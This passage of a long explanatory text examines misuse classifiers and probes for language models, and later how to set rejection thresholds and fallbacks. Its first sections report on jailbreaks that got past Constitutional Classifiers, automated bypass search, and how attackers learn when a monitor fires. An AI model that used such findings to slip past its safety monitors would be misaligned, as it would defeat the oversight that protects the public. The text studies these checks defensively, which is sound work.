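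The second version fixed much of that. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

The 4.4% therefore comes from a fixed set of prompts, while the 3,000 hours of human effort tested a stricter system that used more compute. A public demonstration in February 2025 came closer to testing the practical design against people. It attracted 339 serious participants, who held more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. One of them used a method that Anthropic judged universal, meaning it worked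 on every question.

The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer contained enough detail, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but the operator of a deployed system could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

### The two-stage design of January 2026

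Further testing showed that judging requests and answers separately left gaps, because an answer can look harmless without the request that explains it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its request. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but used 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read the answers too.

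To recover the cost, the researchers put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. The first stage sees all traffic and sends anything suspicious to the second, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage therefore costs some computation but doesn't refuse anyone, so its threshold can be much lower. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost as:

**total cost = cost of stage 1 + share sent on × cost of stage 2**

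If the first stage uses 0.1% of the main model's computation and sends 5% of traffic to a second stage that uses 20%, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%. Running the second stage on all traffic would take 20%. If the first stage sent on 20% of traffic instead of 5%, the total would rise to 4.1%.

The formula also shows why the first stage has to be very cheap. In the researchers' first two-stage system, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic. For every 100 units that the second stage would cost on all traffic, the first stage cost about 33 and the second only 10, so the screening made up 77% of the bill. The final system uses a linear probe instead:

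**score at token t = σ(w · h_t + b)**

Here h_t is the list of activations at that token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens. In the earlier tests of probes, each new score counted for half of a running average. A single token scoring 1 among zeros raises the average to only 0.5, while four in a row raise it to 0.94.

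The probe is difficult to train because each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the exchange while the model is still writing. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score such openings as harmful, although most conversations that begin that way stay harmless. The researchers' method gives most weight to the tokens that already look harmful, so a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange carries almost no penalty.

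When the probe's score passes its threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination worked better than either alone. The probe's and classifier's rankings of jailbreak attempts were also less similar than those of two separate classifiers, and this independence makes a second check useful.

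Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Extra computation (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

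A vulnerability counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a computational overhead of roughly 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The refusal rate comes from a month in which the system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users.

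The reduction in compute is the most convincing of these results. The refusal rate fell by about a third, from the 0.073% in the table to 0.05%, and both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop, but that compares the 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025, which were based on about 19 conversations.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the 198,000 attempts suggest. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, which had 0.0187 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 (198 × 0.0187). The chance of finding one or none would be about 12%, if discoveries were independent. The researchers also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions between the first two campaigns and the last two. The final system may well be the strongest of the four, but finding only one serious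 vulnerability in it isn't enough to establish that.

### A million exchanges, a hundred of them harmful

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, and for most users it is. It looks different to whoever has to review the flags. Suppose an operator handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its check detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

**true flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95**

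**false flags = 999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 500**

Only 95 of the 595 flags, or 16%, are correct. The check is accurate by any ordinary standard, and yet five out of six people it stops have done nothing wrong. This happens because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. A better detection rate would barely help, since catching all 100 would raise the share to only 17%. The false-positive rate matters far more:

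| False-positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 66% |

An operator that treated every flag as proof of bad intent would wrong many people. A flag is better grounds for refusing one answer, or for passing the request to a weaker model as Claude Fable 5 does, than for closing an account.

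Small tests can't measure very low false-positive rates. For a classifier that detects questions about nuclear weapons, Anthropic reported 94.8% detection and no false positives in preliminary testing on synthetic data. But Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that a check with no false positives in 3,217 harmless sessions could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.12%. At that rate, a million harmless exchanges would produce 1,200 false positives.

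Using two stages reduces both false flags and detection, because an exchange has to set off both stages to be flagged. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 97% of those it receives, the system catches 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%. Improving the second stage cannot recover the 2% that the first stage misses, because the second stage never receives them.

### Google's, OpenAI's and downloadable checks

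Google DeepMind's published work covers requests for help with cyberattacks, where the boundary is harder to draw than for nerve agents. A security engineer who checks a company's defences and a criminal who plans to break in may ask nearly the same question. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes and language-model classifiers on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced. The work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. Four of their results show how much the errors depend on the kind of text:

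| Check | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

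The last probe fails on long prompts because it averages across the whole prompt, so 50 suspicious tokens among 900,000 ordinary ones barely affect the average. The selected probe averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so prompt length matters much less. Training an older kind of probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that their best probes perform about as well as the larger Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. That conclusion depends on their overall error measure, which gives a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times the weight of a missed attack because attacks are rarer than ordinary requests. The selected probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash did, which would matter to an operator more worried about attacks.

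Google also combines the two kinds of check, but slightly differently from Anthropic. Its probe accepts requests with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and a language model handles only the cases in between. With Flash as that model, the combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Letting the probe flag requests outright saves computation on obvious attacks, but it also means that some users are refused on the probe's score alone.

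OpenAI's first stage sorts by topic instead of by harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, which describes a fast classifier that decides whether content relates to biology. Only biological content goes on to a second check, which takes more compute. A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so this filter probably misses less, but it also sends harmless content, such as biology homework, to the second stage. An operator with many biologists among its users would therefore save little compute. OpenAI has since also published work on a probe, which Alfano and colleagues list among designs that learn from one label for each turn of a conversation.

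Operators that run their own models can download checks such as Meta's Llama Guard, an early example that classifies both requests and answers against a safety policy. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which introduces the BELLS benchmark, reports that the specialised filters on the market that it tested underperformed. So a product sold as a safety filter may not beat a good general-purpose model with clear instructions.

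Reflection AI's results suggest the opposite, at least for long tasks in which a model uses tools. The company trained a probe on its Beam model to detect cyber misuse, using more than a million labelled passages from such tasks. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the same policy, detected 72.7%.

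Part of that gap may come from the labels. The same automated judge, which calls a language model several times for each passage, labelled both the training and the test data. The probe was trained on that judge's labels, while Kimi K3 was not. On isolated requests from another benchmark, the general models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. They also flagged at most 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions, against 0.56% for the probe, although they judged whole sessions and the probe scored every token.

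In deployment, a probe that needs little arithmetic can still slow the system or require more hardware. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by only 0.6% when the probe ran on a fifth processor alongside the four running Beam, but output per processor was about 20% lower. When the probe shared the original four, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing processors looks like the better choice for most operators.

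### The model's assessment of its own conversation

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, what priority it should have for human review, and whether Claude refused it, with a one-sentence explanation.

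This takes little extra computation because the model that has just answered still holds its intermediate results in memory, whereas a separate classifier has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the extra computation at under 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. The 78% measures agreement with the classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

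Larger models are much better at assessing themselves. 凤凰网 reports that, at the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. A model trained without any examples of fraud still caught more than 80% of fraudulent conversations, which a probe trained on fixed categories would be less likely to do.

The same report explains why Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to block answers. In a test of live blocking, self-assessment cut the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can tell from a block that the check has fired. They get no such feedback when the check runs without blocking answers. Self-assessment may also be weak at blocking because a model persuaded to treat a harmful request as innocent could easily describe it as innocent afterwards.

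A false-positive rate of 1% would also be far too high for blocking, because it would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer each night and refers customers with many serious flags to its safety team. If false flags were independent, a customer with 200 harmless conversations would get about two, and the chance of getting ten or more would be less than one in 20,000. But they are not independent, because a security company's conversations resemble one another and may all be flagged for the same mistaken reason. A reviewer therefore still has to read some of the flagged conversations, which raises a privacy question that blocking a single answer does not.

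### Determined users

Determined users have got past every generation of these checks. One participant found a universal method during the 2025 public demonstration. Testers found four more against a later version of the same design, after an average of 27 hours' work, and one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours. Nobody in Anthropic's reward programme found a universal method against the first two-stage system, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The January 2026 system had one serious vulnerability and no known universal one when they published.

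A month later, outside researchers automated the search for jailbreaks. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and success against GPT-5's request classifier, without people supplying the starting attacks. Arguments based on hours of human effort are weaker if a program can do the searching, because a bypass no longer requires 30 or 100 hours of an expert's time. The operator then has to rely more on noticing the attempts.

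The checks still make misuse harder, and getting past one often makes the answer worse. Two methods that had worked against the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find a method that harms the answers less.

Researchers disagree about whether probes are especially hard to deceive. Anthropic argues that an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than how it represents a request internally. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier warned that probes might be less robust to direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. Testers found few vulnerabilities in the final system, but they attacked the probe and the classifier together, so the result doesn't show whether the probe alone is hard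 to deceive.

Tests on recorded attacks don't show how well a probe works against attackers who adapt to it. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, their probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had never faced the probe and so couldn't adapt to it. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. Kramár and colleagues say their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

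Outside testing has become more informative but harder to arrange. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers, will not get access to the two companies' new models. Anthropic does invite security researchers to report ways past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It has also proposed a scale for how serious a jailbreak is, because it says developers and governments have not agreed on one. Until they do, different companies' counts of serious vulnerabilities can't be compared.

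## Setting the thresholds

Every check described so far compares a score with a threshold that someone has to choose. A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but discards more good predictions. The choice depends on how much worse an error is than using the fallback, and on how well the score predicts errors.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a lender's fallback, a review by a loan officer, costs 1 unit and a wrong prediction costs 20. If the prediction for an applicant has probability p of being wrong, using it costs 20p on average. That is less than 1 when p is below 1/20, so the lender should use the prediction only if its chance of error is below 5%. For any pair of costs, the rule that Chow derived for cheque-reading machines becomes:

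**answer if P(error | x) < cost of abstaining / cost of an error**

A prediction with a 2% chance of error costs 0.4 on average and should go through, while one with a 12% chance costs 2.4 and should go to the officer. The cost of a review should also include the officers' own mistakes. If they are wrong 2% of the time, a review costs 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, and the limit on the chance of error rises to 7%.

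For a yes-or-no prediction, a 5% limit means answering "yes" when the probability of yes is above 95%, "no" when it is below 5%, and abstaining in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of each threshold the probability falls. The answer is "yes" at both 96% and 99%, for example, so the estimates have to be accurate only near the thresholds.

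### When the stated probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule uses the true probability of error, but a deployer has only an estimate. If a model estimates a 3% chance of error when the true chance is 10%, the rule accepts the case at an average cost of 2, twice the cost of a review. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow's second paper, shows that the error rate of an optimal system follows from how its rejection rate changes with the threshold. A deployer could therefore calculate the error rate without labelled cases, but only if the estimated probabilities were right. If the model were overconfident, the calculated rate would be too low and could hide the extra errors.

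Deployers usually correct inaccurate risk estimates by recalibrating them. They collect labelled cases, and if the model was wrong on 10% of those with a stated risk of 3%, they change the stated risk to 10%. This normally leaves the order of the cases unchanged, which is why Rabanser concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. If a model states a 4% risk both for easy cases, where it fails 1% of the time, and for hard cases, where it fails 12% of the time, no threshold on the stated risk can separate them.

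Separate thresholds for each class can help when the errors in a classifier's confidence differ by class. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, consider a classifier that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. A single threshold accepts too many cases of the first and rejects too many of the second. They report a proof that, at any given rejection rate, some set of thresholds, one per predicted class, is at least as accurate as a single threshold. Their experiment on images of farmland is weaker evidence because they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels that they used to measure accuracy, which gave five thresholds more opportunity than one to overfit that sample.

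An operator might also state the threshold in the prompt and leave a language model to apply it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this with Gemma 27B. Without instructions, the model tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39%. If that confidence were accurate, such a low limit would be right only where an error is about 1.6 times as bad as an abstention. With an explicit threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. A program outside the model can compare the confidence with the threshold exactly.

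### The risk–coverage curve

A deployer can measure errors on held-out cases (labelled cases not used to build the predictor or the check) instead of trusting stated probabilities. The deployer ranks these cases by score, with the most trusted first, and records at each point in the list how many cases a threshold there would accept and how many of the accepted predictions are wrong. Plotting the error rate among accepted cases against the share accepted gives the risk–coverage curve.

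The table adds two stricter thresholds to the first worked example of coverage, in which a check let through 800 of 1,000 cases. The last column is the total penalty, with 20 points for each error let through and 1 point for each use of the fallback.

| Cases accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | 95% upper bound | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 770 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 600 |
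| 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 9.6% | 1,600 |

Accepting 500 cases costs the same as accepting 800 because the additional 300 cases contain 15 errors, or 5%, which is the break-even rate. If the score ranks cases well, the earlier cases in that group will contain fewer errors than the later ones, so the threshold with the lowest total cost will accept between 500 and 800 cases.

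A better score gives a lower curve for the same predictor. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores for a network that classified ImageNet photographs. One was the highest softmax probability, and the other measured how much the network's answer varied when it was run repeatedly with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the other.

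Many organisations can't quantify the harm of an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that has to decide when to disengage, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) mentions cases where the costs of an error and a rejection have different physical units. A deployer can instead set a maximum selective risk and accept as many cases as possible within it. Or it can fix the coverage and minimise the risk, for example if its staff can review only 200 cases a day. For restricted subjects, where harmful requests are rare, operators often start from the number of false flags they can tolerate. Franc and colleagues prove that Chow's costs, a target risk and a target coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases whose chance of error is below some limit.

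The limits themselves can be very different, though, because Chow's 5% applies to each case, while a target for selective risk applies to the average over accepted cases. A lender that asks for "at most 5% errors" is setting a target for the average, but may think it is applying Chow's rule. In the table, accepting 800 cases gives a selective risk of only 2.5%, so the lender can accept more. If errors are spread evenly over the last 200 cases, the average reaches 5% at 880 cases, with 44 errors. The last 80 predictions are wrong 30% of the time, so using each one costs 6 on average, compared with 1 for a review. Accepting them raises the total cost from 600 to 1,000.

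### Putting a bound on the error rate

Five errors in 500 accepted cases is 1%, but the true rate could easily be higher, since another 500 cases might contain eight errors or three. A one-sided upper bound b is the error rate at which so few errors would be unlikely. For k errors in m accepted cases, it solves:

**Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ**

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. With k = 5, m = 500 and δ = 0.05, b is about 2.1%. More cases tighten the bound slowly. At the same error rate, with 50 errors in 5,000 accepted cases, b is still about 1.3%. When k is zero, the formula reduces to the one the uncertainty wrapper uses for its error-free leaves.

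This calculation assumes the deployer tested a single threshold. Someone who tries many and keeps the best is likely to pick one whose error rate was low on that sample partly by chance. If ten thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of a bound that was too low, the chance of at least one such bound would be about 40%. The standard correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With ten, each bound uses δ = 0.005, and the bound for 5 errors in 500 rises from 2.1% to 2.8%.

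Geifman and El-Yaniv built this correction into an automatic search. The user supplies a trained classifier, a score, a target risk and δ. The search starts in the middle of the ranked list and computes the bound there. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to a looser threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. For m held-out cases this takes about log₂ m steps, or 10 for 1,000 cases, and each step uses δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉. The guarantee is:

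**P(selective risk > reported bound) < δ**

The probability refers to the draw of the held-out cases, which must be independent and come from the same population as future cases. If the score ranks cases poorly, the reported bound may be well above the target.

With δ at 0.1% and a target error rate of 2%, the method accepted 85% of the test images from CIFAR-10. It accepted only 21% from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with ten times as many classes, and 26% from ImageNet. The error rates among the accepted images were 1.5%, 1.9% and 1.6% respectively, all within the target. The networks tested are old, and a better one would accept more images at the same error rate.

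The published proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. It assumes the search's thresholds are fixed in advance, but the search picks each one after seeing how the previous one did on the same cases. A deployer who writes down ten thresholds before looking at the data can safely use the 2.8%. Dividing δ by 1,000, the number of possible thresholds, also works and gives 4.0%. The simplest solution is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and compute the bound on another, which needs no correction but requires more labelled data.

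### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods give a different kind of guarantee, with very few assumptions about the predictor. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting λ that makes a system more cautious as it increases, and a loss that can only fall or stay the same as λ rises. Let R̂ₙ(λ) be the average loss on n held-out cases, B the largest possible loss and α the target. The method uses:

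**λ̂ = the smallest λ for which n/(n + 1) · R̂ₙ(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α**

The term B/(n + 1) accounts for the next case by assuming that its loss is as large as possible. The method then guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 cases are equally probable. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss equals their average, which λ̂ keeps below α. Cases drawn independently from one population meet this requirement. The guarantee doesn't cover a lender that sets its threshold during a boom and uses it in a recession, because loan applications from the two periods aren't exchangeable.

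Selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, doesn't fit this method directly because a stricter threshold can raise it. If the threshold removes only correct predictions, errors become a larger share of the accepted cases. But a stricter threshold can't raise the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, so the method can limit that share instead. For a target of 1% and 1,000 held-out cases, the formula requires (errors + 1) / 1,001 ≤ 0.01, so the lender can loosen its threshold as long as it accepts no more than nine errors. This limits accepted errors to 1% of all applications. If the lender accepts 60% of applications, the limit among those accepted is about 1.7%.

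*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk. The extension depends on how stable the chosen threshold is when one case is removed from the sample. The more stable it is, the smaller the safety margin the deployer needs. On ImageNet, with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90%, the margin was 0.6 percentage points, and adding it raised accuracy from just under 90% to just over. Learn then Test, an older method with a stronger guarantee, was much more cautious and accepted fewer images. Angelopoulos estimates the margin by resampling the held-out cases and leaves to future work a proof that this estimate is reliable.

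Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the chance that a particular deployer ends up with a bad threshold. Conformal risk control instead limits the average error across all the held-out samples a deployer might have drawn, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used this method to limit the missed share of polyps in medical images to 10%, the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the splits exceeded 10%. The guarantee allows this, although some of the spread is noise from measuring on only 781 images. A hospital sets its threshold once, from one sample, so it would probably prefer Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee.

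### Groups inside the average

Neither guarantee applies to a single case or to any particular group of cases. Suppose 450 of the 500 accepted cases come from a main hospital and contain one error, while 50 come from a small clinic and contain four. The overall rate is still 1% and the bound of 2.1% is still valid, but the clinic's error rate is 8%.

Small groups are also hard to measure. The upper bound for the clinic is about 17%, and even with no errors in 50 cases it would be 5.8%. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors should replace simple comparisons of group rates with statistical tests suited to each group's size. They should also work out the smallest gap the data could reveal. Otherwise they will raise false alarms about small groups and overlook real gaps in large ones.

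Abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds on five image and text datasets in which a misleading clue often goes with the right answer. In one, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and the misleading clue is words such as "not". When the threshold cut overall coverage from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

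In a test of recognising hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. The model was wrong about most of this group and often confident when wrong. Suppose it is right about 40 people in a group of 100, but is confident enough to answer for only 10 of those 40 and 30 of the other 60. Its accuracy for the group falls from 40% to 25% when it abstains on the rest. Jones and colleagues prove that, when the distribution of confidence is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, increasing abstention steadily raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and steadily lowers it for one that starts below.

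Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid on chest X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may still need a diagnosis. A confidence threshold will not send these patients to a doctor if the model assigns high confidence to its wrong predictions.

Jones and colleagues correct the predictor before adding the threshold. They trained it with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. This made accuracy much more even across groups, and abstention then helped the worst group on all five tasks, although small gaps remained on two. The method needs group labels for the training data, which a deployer may not have. Setting a separate threshold for each group would require knowing each person's group when the system is in use, which a lender may not be allowed to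 consider. Separate thresholds would also do little for a group in which higher confidence goes with lower accuracy.

### When abstention helps

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, asks when a stricter threshold can be relied on to improve accuracy. Let c be the confidence score. The theorem states that accuracy among accepted cases never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones". That means:

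**for every a < b: average accuracy where a ≤ c < b is no higher than average accuracy where c ≥ b**

The proof is that raising the threshold from a to b removes the cases in between, which lowers average accuracy only if those cases were more accurate than the ones that remain. A stronger condition, that a case with higher confidence is never less likely to be right, guarantees that there are no inversion zones. Doku admits that the conditions "essentially require that confidence means what it should". A deployer can test for them by sorting held-out cases into bands by confidence and looking for a band that is more accurate than the cases above it.

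Doku explains why the condition fails. Uncertainty may come from having too few observations, as with a new customer, or from a change in the world since the data were collected. A score based on the number of observations, a simple data-sufficiency check, should detect the first but not the second. Doku tested this on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predicted ratings, in stars, after withholding the least confident predictions.

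| Test cases | Confidence score | None withheld | 10% withheld | 25% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Number of ratings for the film | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings | Number of ratings for user and film | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings | How recent the ratings are | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later ratings | Agreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |
| Later ratings | Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |

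For new users, withholding more predictions based on a count of the user's past ratings kept lowering the error. For later ratings, using the same kind of count lowered the error at first, but withholding more predictions then raised it above the level with no withholding, because users with long histories had changed their tastes. Agreement among several models worked best for deciding which predictions to withhold.

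The condition also held for 10,000 hospital stays that a model sorted into care pathways. Accuracy rose from 35% with no threshold to 64% at 23% coverage and 99% at 0.9% coverage. So a threshold can satisfy the theorem and still leave almost all cases to the fallback.

There is less evidence on changing conditions, and it comes mainly from this one set of film ratings. The differences there are hundredths of a star, although the rise from 1.021 to 1.035 is well outside the range that random withholding produced. Doku also reports that updating the thresholds on recent data made the error slightly worse, but that result comes entirely from the first of four time periods, when there were no recent data to update on. In the other three, updating made almost no difference. This fits Rabanser's point about calibration, since new thresholds don't change a bad ranking.

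A score can pass Doku's test for the whole population but fail it within a group, as happened in the hair-colour task. Deployers should therefore repeat the test for each group that has enough cases.

### Combining several checks

A threshold that looks reasonable for one check may be too strict for a system with several. If three independent checks each refuse 3% of good cases, the share refused by at least one is:

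**1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%**

If three independent checks each refuse 3% of good cases, together they refuse about 8.7%, and ten such checks would refuse about 26%. To keep the total at 3%, each of the three could refuse only about 1%. Real checks are seldom independent, so the total for three checks that each refuse 3% can range from 3%, if they all refuse the same good cases, to 9%, if they never overlap. The deployer can find the real figure only by running all the checks on the same held-out cases.

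Overlap also affects whether a check is worth having. Suppose a third check fires on 40 of 1,000 held-out cases, 10 of them errors. With the costs used above, it appears to save 200 units and cost 40. But if the first two checks already stop nine of those errors and two of the good cases, the third catches only one more error and wrongly refuses 28 more good cases. It then saves 20 units and costs 29, so the system would do better without it or with a stricter condition for firing.

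For the same reason, the deployer should choose the thresholds together, although this makes lucky results a much bigger problem. Ten possible thresholds for each of three checks give 1,000 combinations. Correcting for all of them raises the upper bound on the error rate from 2.1% to 4.0% when there are 5 errors in 500 accepted cases. If the deployer uses a second set of labelled cases only after the thresholds are final, the bound returns to 2.1% for the same number of errors.

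## Choosing what happens when a check fires

When a check fires, the system withholds the predictor's output, and the deployer needs a fallback for the applicant, patient or passenger. The threshold examples gave every fallback the same fixed loss, but in practice the loss depends on which fallback the deployer chooses and, for some fallbacks, on how often the system uses them.

| Fallback | When it suits | Main drawback |
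|---|---|---|
| Give no answer | Nobody depends on the answer, or the deployer forbids it | People may turn to a worse source |
| Ask for more data | The missing item exists and is cheap to get | Delay |
| Clip the output to a range | Somebody knows which values are plausible | Can disguise a fault |
| Use a simpler or weaker model | That model is more reliable on such cases, or less dangerous | May have the same gaps as the first |
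| Pass the case to a person | People do better on such cases and have time | Limited capacity |
| Move to a safe state | A machine is in motion and cannot continue its task | May endanger or obstruct others |

Which of these responses are suitable depends on why the check fired. If a loan application lacks a salary figure, the lender should ask for it. If the file is complete but similar borrowers default half the time, asking for the same documents again won't help. The fishing-boat owner's application should go to a loan officer because a simpler model trained on the same past loans would have no more data on seasonal earnings. Nobody should estimate whether a customer is pregnant, so the only suitable fallback for that request is a refusal. A weaker model is a suitable fallback for a restricted subject only when the danger comes from the stronger model's ability.

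A fallback can also fail, so it needs its own fallback. For example, an applicant may never send the missing payslip, so the lender has to decide in advance whether the application then expires or goes to an officer.

### Clipping an output to a permitted range

Clipping replaces a number outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. For an output a and limits L and U:

**clip(a) = min(max(a, L), U)**

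An analyst who expects a product's best price to lie between £8 and £12 would clip a recommendation of £15 to £12 and leave one of £10 alone. If the best price is £10, clipping the £15 recommendation cuts the error from £5 to £2. Suppose profit falls as the price moves away from the best one in either direction. Then clipping can't do harm when the best price is inside the range, because any price it changes moves closer to the best one. But if the analyst is wrong and the best price is £15, clipping makes a correct recommendation £3 too low.

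Whether the analyst improves the decisions therefore depends on what the algorithm gets wrong. Its recommendations vary widely when it has only a few sales to learn from, so even a rough range from the analyst removes some of the worst. As data accumulate, a well-designed algorithm approaches the best price. The analyst then usually adds no benefit, because a correct range leaves the price unchanged and an incorrect one makes it worse.

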